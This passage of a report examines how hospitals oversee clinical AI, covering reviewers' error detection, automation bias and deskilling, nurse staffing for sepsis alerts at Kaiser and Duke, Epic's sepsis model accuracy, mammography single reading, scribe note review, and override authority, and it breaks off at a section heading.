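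Physicians spent about 40% less time reviewing the AI's work than physicians in an earlier study had spent on a full text consultation. This comparison counts only physicians' time. Reviewing the AI's work took slightly longer than reviewing the human interviewers' work, probably because the AI's notes were wordier, and reviewers said reading and editing them took considerable effort.

The errors in Vedadi and colleagues' study were the AI's own, not planted. In one case the AI missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so considered an inflamed gallbladder less likely. The researchers judged that reviewers could consistently correct invented or misstated details. These reviewers did much better than those in Biro's study, perhaps because they had the transcript beside the note and were told to act as if responsible for the outcome.

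Their editing helped the diagnoses less, improving quality in only 4 of the AI's 60 cases (6.7%) and reducing it in 13 (21.7%). The same reviewers improved 20% of the less experienced physicians' cases, so they added more where the first attempt was worse. The drop in quality is weaker evidence than it appears for Emanuel's claim that doctors spoil good answers, because reviewers often shortened the AI's notes by cutting the justification for the diagnosis. Independent raters may have marked the notes down for this even if the patient would have been no worse off.

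Independent physicians approved of the reviewer's final decision in only half of the AI's cases, mainly because they thought the reviewer had not edited the note appropriately. The design requires a physician to authorise the advice before the patient gets it, but the physician can still make a poor decision. The draft diagnosis may influence the reviewer just as the wrong categories influenced the radiologists. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that their study probably understates what clinicians can do, because the human interviewers had no training in holding back advice.

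### What a simulation leaves out

Errors are rarely as common in practice as in these experiments, where the AI was wrong in 22% of Biro's drafts, 30% of the later mammograms and half of the Pakistani cases. AI scribes may err almost that often, but a hospital would be unlikely to keep an imaging tool that did. Clinicians who see a wrong answer only once in a hundred cases have less reason to stay alert, so they could catch a smaller share of rare errors than the experiments suggest.

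Other differences favour the clinician. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised studies have used fixed written cases or structured tasks instead of a consultation that unfolds as the doctor asks questions. A doctor on a ward can go back to the patient, repeat a blood test or ask a colleague.

Clinicians can also ignore the tool. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals in New York City and found that they used only 19.4% of the AI's message drafts. The software wrote a draft for every message, and 80% of the messages got no response, so low use does not mean that they rejected the other drafts as faulty. Whatever the reason, errors in unused drafts never reach patients, and an experiment that gives every participant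 a draft to work on can't measure this protection.

The most important gap is workload. None of the experiments described here varied time pressure, so they can't show how many more errors clinicians would miss on a busy night. The Pakistani physicians had an average of 12.5 minutes for each case, while a nurse answering her third sepsis alert may have a few seconds. The nearest evidence comes from *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, which both report that automation bias grows as an output becomes harder to verify. Time pressure could plausibly have a similar effect, since time spent checking keeps other patients waiting.

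A useful trial would give clinicians the same faulty AI outputs at two or three levels of workload and interrupt some of the clinicians partway through. Until someone runs one, a hospital should treat the rate at which clinicians catch errors in laboratory studies as a first estimate and measure its own rate.

### Keeping the ability to take over

All of these experiments also tested clinicians at a single point in their careers, most of whom had learned their work without AI. Gaube and colleagues distinguish detecting an AI's errors from handover, in which a person takes over because the system has failed or reached the limit of what it can do. Both depend on skills that clinicians may lose if the AI usually does the work.

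The best-known evidence of this is a 2025 study of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Endoscopists who had regularly used AI to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, found fewer of them when they worked without it. *Flight rules for clinical AI*, by Ong, Merle and colleagues, reports that the detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points. A fall of that size matters because patients with missed adenomas are more likely to develop cancer before their next examination.

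The study was observational, so it can't establish that AI caused the fall. The patients might have differed between the two periods, or the clinics might have become busier. Even if AI was responsible, the endoscopists may have grown used to waiting for the software's prompt rather than lost their skill, and that habit could fade after a few weeks without the software. Ong and colleagues call the result a potential dependency effect, which is about as much as the evidence supports.

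Airlines faced the same problem decades ago. One senior pilot called younger colleagues "children of the magenta line" because they depended on the coloured course line that the computer draws on the display and lacked the confidence to fly by hand. In 2013, Asiana Airlines Flight 214 crashed at San Francisco after its pilots set the automatic throttle incorrectly, relied on it to control their speed, and did not notice that the aircraft was flying too slowly to stay in the air.

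Airlines now try to keep pilots skilled and attentive. They encourage pilots to fly by hand on routine flights when the weather is good or the workload is low. Pilots also record figures such as altitude and remaining fuel at regular intervals and compare them with the plan, which makes them keep track of what the aircraft is doing. The European Union requires 48 hours of simulator training every three years, though the details vary by jurisdiction. If pilots no longer understand what the automation is doing, they are supposed to reduce it step by step, or switch it off, until they do.

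Ong and colleagues want hospitals to adopt similar habits. Clinicians would handle a minimum number of cases without AI, and the hospital would use those cases to check whether their performance was slipping. Simulations would include cases in which the AI fails. Where AI has become routine, the hospital would also occasionally switch it off without warning to see how staff cope. Trainees might have to show basic competence before using AI, because doctors who have always had it may never learn the skills that older colleagues risk losing.

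If AI finds adenomas that endoscopists miss, patients examined during an unannounced break from it may get worse care so that later patients can get better care. Ong and colleagues do not resolve this problem. Simulators and stored scans avoid it, and they also let the hospital plant errors and measure how often its clinicians catch them. They suit radiology much better than conversations or physical examinations, which are harder to reproduce.

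Medicine also lacks some of what makes the aviation rules work. An automatic landing system has certified limits for wind and other conditions, and pilots may not use it outside them. Language models have no comparable limits and can be wrong without giving any sign of it, so a doctor may not know when to take over. Hospitals also rarely know how well their doctors perform unaided, because few specialties test them again after their final exams. The UK's diabetic eye screening programme, by contrast, regularly tests the people who grade its images, so it would have a baseline if AI took over part of their work.

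## Workflow and staffing: who does the checking and how long it takes

Some hospitals have dealt with the workload by making the check part of a particular nurse's job. Kaiser Permanente and Duke University's health system moved alerts from busy ward and emergency staff to nurses who had time to look into them. Their programmes are older than most of the AI now in hospitals, but they show in unusual detail what checking involves.

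### Kaiser Permanente's remote nurses

Kaiser Permanente Northern California, which owns 21 hospitals, runs a programme called Advance Alert Monitor. Every hour, its model estimates the chance that a ward patient will die there or need an unplanned move to intensive care within the next 12 hours. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, 2020) reports that the model raises an alert when that chance reaches 8%. At that threshold, it produces about one new alert a day for every 35 patients and catches 49% of those who deteriorate.

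In a two-hospital pilot, doctors and nurses could see the scores on their own screens. When Kaiser extended the programme, it removed the scores from those screens to limit alert fatigue and put a remote nurse between the model and the ward. An alert now goes through five steps:

1. A specially trained nurse, who works remotely and watches all 21 hospitals, sees the alert and reviews the patient's chart.
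2. If the chart supports the alert, the remote nurse contacts the hospital's rapid-response nurse, whose job is to attend to ward patients who are getting worse. The two review the case together.
3. The rapid-response nurse assesses the patient and contacts the physician.
4. The physician decides whether to start a rescue plan, which may include a move to intensive care, or to call the palliative care team, or both.
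5. The remote nurse goes back to the chart later to make sure that the assessment took place.

The rapid-response nurse has three hours to act on an alert, and AHRQ's *Advance Alert Monitor Program* (2023) reports compliance of over 90%. The window can be this long because the model is meant to give up to 12 hours' notice, but it would be far too long for a patient who was already collapsing. Kaiser measures compliance by looking for a standard note in the chart, so the figure reflects whether nurses recorded an assessment on time, not how good it was.

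Kaiser decided that each hospital needed 4.2 full-time equivalent (FTE) rapid-response nurses with no regular patients, enough to keep one on duty at all hours. Paulson, Dummett and colleagues (2020), in *What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done?*, report about 16,000 alerts a year across the 21 hospitals, or roughly two a day at each. Each hospital therefore schedules more than 11 hours of nurse time per alert. When they aren't handling alerts, the nurses spend much of their time visiting other high-risk patients.

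Kaiser introduced the programme at 19 hospitals in turn between August 2016 and January 2019. Escobar compared patients who triggered an alert at a hospital where the programme was running with patients who would have triggered one at a hospital where it was not. Within 30 days, 15.8% of patients with the programme and 20.4% of those without it died. After adjustment for severity of illness and other differences, the risk of death was 16% lower with the programme (relative risk 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90). Patients who never triggered an alert did no worse with the programme, which suggests that the nurses' attention to patients with alerts did not harm the others.

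This is good evidence by the standards of observational studies, but Kaiser randomised the order of only the first three hospitals and ordered the rest for practical reasons. Escobar also found no clear change in how often staff measured vital signs or in the treatments they gave, so the study can't explain why fewer patients died. A general change in the hospitals' culture might explain some of the drop in deaths. A smaller randomised trial of deterioration alerts, which Escobar describes as more rigorous, found shorter hospital stays but no fall in deaths or intensive care admissions.

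Kaiser Permanente reports that the programme has run at all 21 hospitals since 2019. Escobar's outcome figures end in February 2019 and come from insured patients in a closely integrated system.

### Duke's Sepsis Watch

Before building its own sepsis model, Duke sent automated warnings to its ward nurses. The warnings tired the nurses, who largely ignored them, and did not reduce deaths or unplanned moves to intensive care. The designers of the new model therefore sent its alerts to rapid-response nurses. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes the resulting system, Sepsis Watch, which went live in the emergency department of Duke University Hospital in November 2018.

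A rapid-response nurse carries a tablet that lists the department's patients. The software checks every five minutes for patients who already meet the criteria for sepsis, and every hour it updates each patient's risk of developing it. The nurse phones the emergency physician about every patient who meets the criteria or is at high risk, and moves the patient to the treatment list only after the physician confirms sepsis. The nurse then tracks the "bundle", a set of tests and treatments due within three and six hours, and phones the bedside nurse if, for example, antibiotics have been ordered but not given.

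That last call originally went to a charge nurse, who was supposed to pass the message on. The team changed this after finding that the message needed to go directly to the person looking after the patient.

Duke's rapid-response nurses did this work alongside their other duties across the hospital, without a separate post for it, and handed the tablet over at the end of each 12-hour shift. On an average day, about 14 patients met the sepsis criteria and another 7 were at high risk, so the nurses had about 21 patients to phone about in a department with some 80,000 visits a year. The team set the model's threshold so that a single nurse would get no more than four high-risk alerts an hour.

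Sendak and colleagues estimate that building the programme took about 8,000 hours of staff time, or nearly four people working for a year, not counting the students and trainees who helped. In the last month before the launch, the team spent almost a dozen hours a week building relationships between rapid-response nurses and emergency physicians, who had previously had little to do with each other.

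The evidence that Sepsis Watch helped patients is much weaker than the evidence for Kaiser's programme. Before Sepsis Watch began, 50.9% of patients who developed sepsis in the department got their antibiotics, blood cultures and lactate test within three hours. Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Sepsis Watch™* claims that compliance with the three-hour bundle doubled during the pilot, compared with the average of the previous two years. Doubling 50.9% would give more than 100%, so the claim must rest on a different measure or group of patients. It is also a simple before-and-after comparison of treatment times by the programme's own developers. Sendak and colleagues planned to study deaths as a secondary outcome but did not report any results.

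Duke extended Sepsis Watch to its two community hospitals in 2019 and has since revised it. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Intrapreneurs 2025* (2025) lists the expansion of "Sepsis Watch 2.0" into one of them, Duke Regional. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested the model in the emergency departments of another health system, Summa Health.

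In May 2025 Duke launched a broader model, for deterioration of any kind, in its step-down units, which care for patients who need closer watching than an ordinary ward provides. According to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation, the system pages a charge nurse on the rapid-response team 8.7 times a day at the main hospital. At Duke Raleigh, which gets 2.3 pages a day, a nurse reviews the chart, briefly examines the patient, and then either calls the emergency team or tells the responsible doctor and bedside nurse about any concern. Either way, the nurse puts the patient on the rounding list for the next 24 hours. Duke has not yet published any effect on patients.

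To prepare for the same model, staff at Duke Regional first let the software log notifications without acting on them, then compared the notifications with what happened to the patients. They plan to set the alert thresholds based on the model's performance and how many patients the nurses have time to see.

### The Epic model, old and new

Many hospitals get their sepsis model from Epic Systems, which supplies their health record software, but must decide themselves who will answer the model's alerts. In a 2021 study at the University of Michigan, the model's first version missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Abdelqader and colleagues put its overall ability to rank patients by risk at 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

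Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. The ranking score rose to between 0.82 and 0.92, and the new version beat the old one at every site. To compare the sites fairly, the researchers set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. The last column below uses their figures to estimate how many patients the model would flag for the first time each day.

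| Health system | Threshold score | Precision (share of flagged patients with sepsis) | Typical warning before sepsis | Patients first flagged per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 13% | 7.3 hours | About 51 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 26% | 10.3 hours | About 10 |
| Emory Healthcare (six hospitals) | 37 | 25% | 1.9 hours | About 12 per hospital |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 20% | 4.2 hours | About 14 |

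When both versions are set to catch 60% of sepsis cases and miss the other 40%, between 74% and 87% of the patients the new model flags don't have sepsis, compared with 86% to 93% for the older one. The miss rate doesn't count the 10% to 30% of sepsis patients whom the researchers excluded because they met the criteria within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet.

A hospital can't safely copy its threshold from another hospital, which matters for staffing. If Michigan adopted Emory's threshold of 37, it would get far fewer alerts but catch well under 60% of its cases. Epic told the researchers that 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025, while more than 100 health care organisations still used the old one.

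Sending alerts straight to busy nurses may still help patients. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* examined 6,217 patients with sepsis and a different model, COMPOSER, which showed its warnings to nurses in two emergency departments at UC San Diego. Physician's Weekly reports that deaths in hospital fell by 1.9 percentage points after the model went live, a relative fall of 17%. Like Duke's claim, this is a before-and-after comparison, so other improvements in care could have contributed. Still, it is a reason to doubt that every alert needs to go through a specialist nurse, and an accurate model with few alerts may not need one.

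### From alerts to nurses

A hospital can estimate the work of checking before it switches a tool on:

nurse hours per day = alerts per day × minutes per alert ÷ 60

Multiplying the daily hours by 7 and dividing by 40 gives the number of full-time nurses needed, if each works a 40-hour week. Michigan's 51 alerts a day, at 15 minutes each, would take nearly 13 hours a day, or 2.2 full-time nurses. The 15 minutes is an assumption, but a reasonable ceiling, because a nurse who got Duke's maximum of four alerts an hour could not spend longer than that on each.

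Precision strongly affects this figure. At the 60% setting, Michigan's model correctly flagged between six and seven patients with sepsis a day. The table keeps that number fixed and varies only the number of false alarms.

| Precision | Alerts per day | Nurse hours per day | FTE for the checking alone | Nurse time per sepsis case found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% (old Epic model at its worst site) | 95 | 23.8 | 4.2 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
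| 13% (new model, Michigan) | 51 | 12.8 | 2.2 | 1 hour 55 minutes |
| 26% (new model, Oregon) | 26 | 6.4 | 1.1 | 58 minutes |
| 50% (hypothetical) | 13 | 3.3 | 0.6 | 30 minutes |

Checking alerts would take 24 hours of nurse time a day at 7% precision, but only a little over three hours at 50% precision for the same number of sepsis cases.

A hospital can't keep a post filled around the clock with 0.6 of a nurse. A week has 168 hours, so one post takes at least 168 ÷ 40 = 4.2 FTE, before any leave, sickness or training. Kaiser arrived at the same number for its rapid-response nurses. If nurses are away for 15% of their paid hours, the post needs about 4.9 FTE. A dedicated nurse would therefore take the same number of staff in every row of the table. Doubling the model's precision from 13% to 26% would free more than six hours of nursing time a day, but the hospital would benefit only if the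 nurse had other useful work to do in those hours.

Duke gave the alerts to nurses who already had other duties, so an alert may arrive when the nurse is busy with an emergency elsewhere. Kaiser used remote nurses to cover many hospitals at once. At 15 minutes each, Kaiser's 44 alerts a day would take 11 hours, so a single remote post could handle the average load for all 21 hospitals, at 0.2 FTE per hospital. A hospital on its own would need 4.2 FTE for the same cover, which is why Escobar warns that remote monitoring may not be feasible for many hospitals.

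Averages also understate the workload in busy hours. If Michigan's 51 alerts arrived at random, more than four would come in about one hour in 15, and a nurse who spent 15 minutes on each would fall behind. Real alerts are probably more clustered, since emergency departments fill up at certain times of day.

Repeat alerts are a bigger problem. The Michigan estimate counts each patient once, but a model that recalculates every 15 minutes can flag the same patient repeatedly. Duke's deterioration model sent 3,966 notifications about 1,437 hospital stays, nearly three per stay, even though it pauses alerts for several hours after each one. At that rate, Michigan's 51 patients would generate about 140 alerts and 35 hours of checking a day, more than one nurse can do. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts and modelled an eight-hour silence. Duke lengthened its own from four hours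 to six at the nurses' request. However, a patient who suddenly gets worse during the silence won't trigger a new alert.

### Fewer readers for low-risk mammograms

AI can also reduce checking by selecting cases that need less of it. The best evidence comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the trial's AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the software marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images.

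Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI)*, reported results for nearly 106,000 women. Radiologists did about 61,000 readings in the AI group, 44% fewer than the roughly 110,000 in the standard group. But they found more cancers in the AI group, 338 against 262 (6.4 per 1,000 women against 5.0), and called back slightly more women for further tests (2.1% against 1.9%).

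Some cancers found at screening would never have caused harm, so the number of interval cancers is a better test than the number detected. Interval cancers are found between screening rounds and tend to be more aggressive. Gommers and colleagues reported in The Lancet in January 2026 that the AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women and the standard group had 1.76. The difference could be due to chance, but the result met the trial's standard for showing that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse.

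MASAI therefore supports cutting the number of human readers from two to one for most women. A radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial didn't test removing human readers altogether. It also used one AI product and fairly experienced radiologists. A clinic staffed mainly by trainees, who follow wrong AI suggestions more readily, might not get the same results from single reading.

The same idea would be harder to apply to sepsis alerts. The Swedish trial could remove a second reader, which most wards do not have, and could count the cancers that screening missed. A hospital that stopped reviewing low-scoring patients would have to look for missed sepsis afterwards to know whether the rule was safe.

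### What active roll-out added in Kenya

Even a well-designed check may need someone to persuade clinicians to use it. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied AI Consult, a tool that used a language model to review patient records during visits at 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. It showed green for no problem found, yellow for a possible concern and red for a potentially serious one. Clinicians had to look at red warnings before going on, but they still made the final decision.

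Here the software checks the clinician, the reverse of the arrangement in most of the programmes above. The clinician must still judge each warning and act on it, and at first many did not. Early in the study, roughly 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red warning unresolved, whether or not the clinician could see the warnings. Penda then began what the researchers call active deployment, in which colleagues who knew the tool well coached the others, managers tracked how clinicians responded to warnings, and Penda recognised those who used the tool well. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red warning fell to about 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed near 40% among those without it.

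Across 39,849 visits, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, according to physicians who reviewed a sample of the records. Because the study had a comparison group, a general improvement at the clinics is unlikely to explain the fall in red warnings. The effect of the coaching is harder to separate from that of practice, since clinicians were also getting used to the software. Some of the researchers work for OpenAI, whose model the tool used. The randomised Kenyan trial that Ranji cites also suggests that the reduction in errors that reviewers found may not have made patients healthier.

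Staffing estimates should include the coaches' and managers' time. The dozen hours a week that Duke spent building relationships served much the same purpose. Hospitals that budget only for reviewing outputs will leave this work out, and they may then blame the tool when nobody uses it.

### Too few people for the follow-up

The staffing calculation stops when the nurse has checked the alert, but a correct alert creates more work for other people. In Becker's Hospital Review's *As AI identifies more at-risk patients, health systems face a capacity challenge*, leaders of several large US health systems say they don't have enough people to do this work. Sri Adusumalli, a cardiologist and chief health information officer at Penn Medicine, describes AI that finds signs of heart disease on routine scans and heart tracings. Each patient then needs a heart ultrasound and a specialist appointment,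 both of which may have long waiting lists. Staff at Jefferson Health in Philadelphia built AI to search the past year's MRI scans for missed neurological conditions, and it found more patients than the team could see.

Suppose an AI tool flags 50 patients a week for a heart ultrasound, and the clinic has 30 spare slots a week. The waiting list grows by 20 a week, so after ten weeks 200 patients are waiting, and a newly flagged patient will wait almost seven weeks. If one in five has heart disease, those 40 patients are spread throughout the queue. Someone could review the flags first and move the most worrying patients forward, but this would take staff time and wouldn't add slots.

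Michael Pfeffer, Stanford Health Care's chief information and digital officer, wants hospitals to calculate how many more staff a tool will require before they launch it. When Stanford assesses a tool that analyses heart ultrasounds, for example, it considers how many more cardiologists the tool would require. He argues that if a tool is worth having, the hospital should first fix the services that will receive the patients it identifies. This advice is sensible, but a hospital that follows it will sometimes leave disease undetected because it can't treat everyone the tool would find.

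Adusumalli and Pfeffer also doubt that people can review everything. Adusumalli says that people are "terrible at vigilance" over algorithms and that "there are not enough humans". Pfeffer thinks that doctors will not check every AI summary and citation, and that in some cases they don't need to. He thinks people are essential when somebody must act, such as when a deteriorating patient needs fluids. Both men are describing their experience rather than reporting a study. But they run technology at Stanford and Penn, which have more staff than most hospitals, and if those two can't find enough reviewers, a small rural hospital probably can't either.

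### The work of checking AI-written notes

Hospitals buy ambient scribes to save time, so they seldom roster anyone to check the notes, and the checking falls to the clinician who saw the patient. In *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation*, Preston, Habli and colleagues (2026) argue that a scribe changes the work of documentation more than it removes it, because the clinician has to evaluate, correct and sometimes rebuild the scribe's draft instead of writing the note. Their article is a commentary that draws on other people's studies, and it doesn't measure how long this work takes.

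A doctor who sees 20 patients a day and spends two minutes checking each note drafted by an AI scribe needs about 40 minutes a day for checking. If writing the notes used to take two hours, the scribe still saves about 80 minutes. But if the clinic then adds three appointments, the doctor will probably spend less time checking. Preston and colleagues warn about this kind of pressure, in which a hospital that has paid for faster notes comes to see careful review as a delay.

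Delay makes the check harder, because the doctor may have seen several similar patients before reviewing a note. Leaving all 20 notes until the evening is efficient because nothing interrupts the work, but that is when the doctor will remember the morning's patients least well.

Some of the work moves to people who were not at the visit. Suppose a doctor tells a patient that a scan might be worth considering if the pain continues, and the scribe writes that the doctor will arrange a scan. A clerk later finds the note but no order and has to ask the doctor, who has to reopen the chart and try to remember what was said. A study that measured only the doctor's writing time would show time saved on this visit and miss the later work. Preston and colleagues therefore want evaluations to include the time of everyone who uses the note afterwards.

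Preston and colleagues also question whether the software should write the whole note. In some clinics, the doctor could write the assessment and plan while the software helped recall and organise what the patient said. This would save less time, but the doctor would have less to check, and the part of the note most likely to affect treatment would come from the person responsible for it. If a hospital keeps full drafts and relies on review to make them safe, they say it should decide when the review happens, how much time it gets and what the clinician can check the note against. For a doctor with 20 notes, that might mean ten minutes after every five patients, with the transcript on the screen.

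### Places with no reviewer to assign

All of these arrangements depend on the hospital having someone suitable to assign. The single reader in MASAI was a radiologist, and Kaiser's remote nurses could call on a colleague in the same building as the patient. The Tanzanian tuberculosis screening sites have nobody trained to read the X-rays, and staffing one post around the clock would take more than four such people.

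The shortage extends to the experts who would set up and govern the tools. Baka, Krischer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 AI researchers and innovators in 13 countries, including Kenya, Bangladesh and Colombia, for *Human-AI Interaction in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*. The interviewees considered human oversight indispensable, partly because models trained on data from rich countries can be wrong about local patients. But many of the developers, regulators and researchers in these countries have no formal training in AI ethics and governance, so they depend on foreign experts. The study interviewed only one to three people from each country, and they were people who build AI rather than the nurses who would use it.

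Remote review may be the most realistic option for such places, because a few radiologists could serve many clinics, as Kaiser's nurses serve 21 hospitals. They could read only the X-rays for which the software's result was uncertain, plus a random sample of the rest. The clinics would still need reliable connections and someone who could act on the radiologist's answer, and most patients would receive a result that no person had checked.

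### Whether the nurses would do more good at the bedside

An alert programme needs experienced nurses, and most hospitals are short of them. A ward manager could reasonably argue that a hospital able to find 4.2 more nurses should put them on the wards, where they would notice sick patients without software. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, a Korean study, cites a Cochrane review that found no consistent benefit for patients from combining early-warning scores with rapid-response teams. Most of those scores were simpler than Kaiser's model, but the review is still a reason not to assume that an alert and a team will save lives.

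The 19 Kaiser hospitals in Escobar's study had about 153,000 eligible hospitalisations a year with an average stay of 3.5 days, so each hospital had around 77 such patients at any time. If each ward nurse looks after five patients, about 15 nurses are on duty on those wards. By this rough estimate, adding one more nurse around the clock would reduce each nurse's load from 5 patients to about 4.7. This would help a little on every ward, whereas the rapid-response nurse goes to the patients who seem most likely to die.

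The choice is also less stark than it sounds, because Kaiser's rapid-response nurses work at the bedside, examining patients who trigger alerts and visiting others at high risk. Only the remote nurses spend their shifts looking at charts. Because 21 hospitals share them, returning them to the wards would add very little to each hospital's staffing.

The objection is stronger against a dedicated post at a single hospital with an inaccurate model. At 7% precision, a nurse would spend more than three and a half hours on alerts for each sepsis case found, and the model would still miss four cases in ten. Some patients with false alarms would have other illnesses and might benefit from the visit, but a nurse walking the wards might find them too. A hospital like this would probably do better to raise the alert threshold, replace the model or switch it off.

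Neither Kaiser's study nor Duke's can show how much of the benefit came from the AI. Kaiser introduced the model, the remote nurses, the standard response and better access to palliative care together. A nurse with no assigned patients might have prevented as many deaths by visiting the sickest patients on each ward. A hospital group could test this by giving all its hospitals the same extra nurses and switching on the alerts at only half of them, chosen at random.

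## Authority to override, and monitoring after a tool goes live

A nurse who has time to check an alert still needs the authority to act on what she finds. She may be allowed to override a single alert but not to turn off alerts on her ward, and she almost certainly can't remove the software from the hospital. Different people usually hold these three powers.

| Power | Who typically holds it | What it costs to use |
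|---|---|---|
| Override one output | The clinician treating the patient, sometimes only with a senior colleague's agreement | A few minutes, an explanation, and perhaps an argument with a superior |
| Stop using the tool on one unit | Often nobody in particular | A safe substitute, and a case for treating this unit differently from the rest |
| Withdraw the tool from the hospital | Executives or an AI committee | Money already spent, retraining, and the loss of whatever the tool did well |

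Hospitals can easily forget to give someone the authority to pause a tool immediately on a single unit. Suppose a new blood analyser makes a sepsis score unreliable on one ward. Without that authority, nurses might override false alerts for weeks, or executives might withdraw a tool that works everywhere else.

Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose sorting each AI action into one of five levels: giving information, giving advice, preparing an order that a clinician must authorise, acting alone within set limits, and managing care adaptively. If the conditions that justified a level no longer hold, the hospital would withhold the action, move it down a level or suspend it. For example, a discharge agent that normally books appointments alone might need a nurse's approval for each one in the week after the hospital changes its booking system. Liu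 and Liu do not claim to have shown that this makes care safer.

### A refusal in a Nevada emergency department

Nurses often see alerts first but have less formal authority than doctors to depart from a protocol. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes an elderly woman who arrived at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's software flagged possible sepsis, and the charge nurse told a colleague, Adam Hart, to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone and warned that her kidneys could not cope with the fluid, which might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse insisted because of the alert, but Hart refused. A doctor who overheard them ordered dopamine instead, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

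This is Hart's account, and the hospital would not comment on the case. Nobody can know what the fluids would have done, but Hart understood the risk and was standing beside the patient. He lacked only the authority to change the plan, which he got because a doctor happened to be within earshot.

Hospitals write these protocols because ignored alerts also harm patients. Early treatment is very important in sepsis, and nurses who can dismiss any alert will dismiss some real ones. At Duke, ward nurses largely ignored the hospital's early warnings. Mortality was lower at Kaiser hospitals that required nurses to follow up alerts.

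Kaiser's rule also has a drawback. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse on the rapid-response team at Kaiser's hospital in Modesto, told Scientific American that roughly half the alerts from the central monitoring team are false, but that bedside staff must evaluate every one, which takes them away from patients they already know are at high risk. Kaiser said that its care teams still make the decisions and that it tests and monitors the tools. If Mitchell's estimate is right, Kaiser's alerts are much more accurate than those of Epic's newer sepsis model, but the false ones still take staff time away from other patients.

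The rule Mitchell dislikes requires a nurse to look at the patient, whereas the protocol in Hart's case required a treatment. A rule that requires a prompt assessment protects patients from neglected alerts and leaves the nurse free to conclude that the alert is wrong. A rule that requires fluids immediately needs exceptions, such as kidney failure, that a bedside nurse can invoke alone, and she must be able to reach a doctor within minutes.

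Advisory Board (2024) reported a union survey in which 40% of nurses whose hospitals used automated systems to predict outcomes, complications or discharge needs said they could not modify the scores to reflect their own judgment. Nurses do not need to edit the score as long as they can record their disagreement beside it and act on that disagreement. If they could edit it, the hospital would lose track of how well the model performs.

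### Schedules that nurses say they cannot change

*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) describes a fictional nurse who spends a week looking for anyone with the power to override the AI that gave her a shift she had asked not to work. She is a composite of nurses who spoke to the AI Now Institute, the policy research group that published the report in November. According to El Financiero's *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026), the research consisted of eight focus groups with 16 registered nurses in six states between April and June, then a workshop in September with about 60 nurses.

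All the participants belonged to National Nurses United, a union that has campaigned against the way hospitals use AI. Tech Policy Press' *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* describes the union as more outspoken than most US unions, though it does not reject the technology outright. AI Now Institute also has its own standpoint, and its *Expanding Our AI and Healthcare Portfolio* lists worker dignity and democratic accountability among its research concerns. Wells and Park acknowledge that they cannot tell how common the nurses' experiences are.

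The report's most disputed evidence concerns Timpani, which the hospital company HCA Healthcare built with the data-analysis company Palantir. More than 130 HCA hospitals use it to plan nurses' shifts 30 days ahead. Timpani affects how many nurses are on a ward to check the tools used in treatment, though it isn't used in treatment itself. A psychiatric nurse in Missouri, whom the report calls Luke, said that nobody at his hospital can change the schedule. He said that a team in Nashville controls it and that staff can contact the team only through the app.

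HCA replied that nurse leaders at its hospitals can change or override schedules when patients need it. In 2023, one of its directors similarly said that a manager reviews each schedule the software generates, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How HCA Healthcare, Palantir use data to generate nurses' schedules*. Luke's account and HCA's could both be true, since managers may have a power that Luke has never seen them use. The same director said that the software had cut the time spent making schedules from 10–20 hours a month to one hour, which leaves managers less time to notice a bad schedule.

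HCA also argued that comments from 16 union members are not a reasonable measure of the tool. It is right that so few comments can't show how often problems occur. But HCA's own figure, that staff get 98% of their shift preferences, doesn't address Luke's point, because it doesn't show whether a nurse who finds her ward short of staff can get the schedule changed that day. If requests for these changes go through the app, HCA should be able to count them and measure how long each one took.

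The union has since surveyed 256 nurses who use Timpani and says the results show that the tool makes understaffed shifts more likely, according to WUSF's *HCA nurses protest at Tampa tech firm* (2026). Palantir has called the union's claims baseless. A survey by a union in the middle of a campaign can't settle the question, but records of planned and actual staffing before and after Timpani was introduced probably could.

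### Contracts and a bill in California

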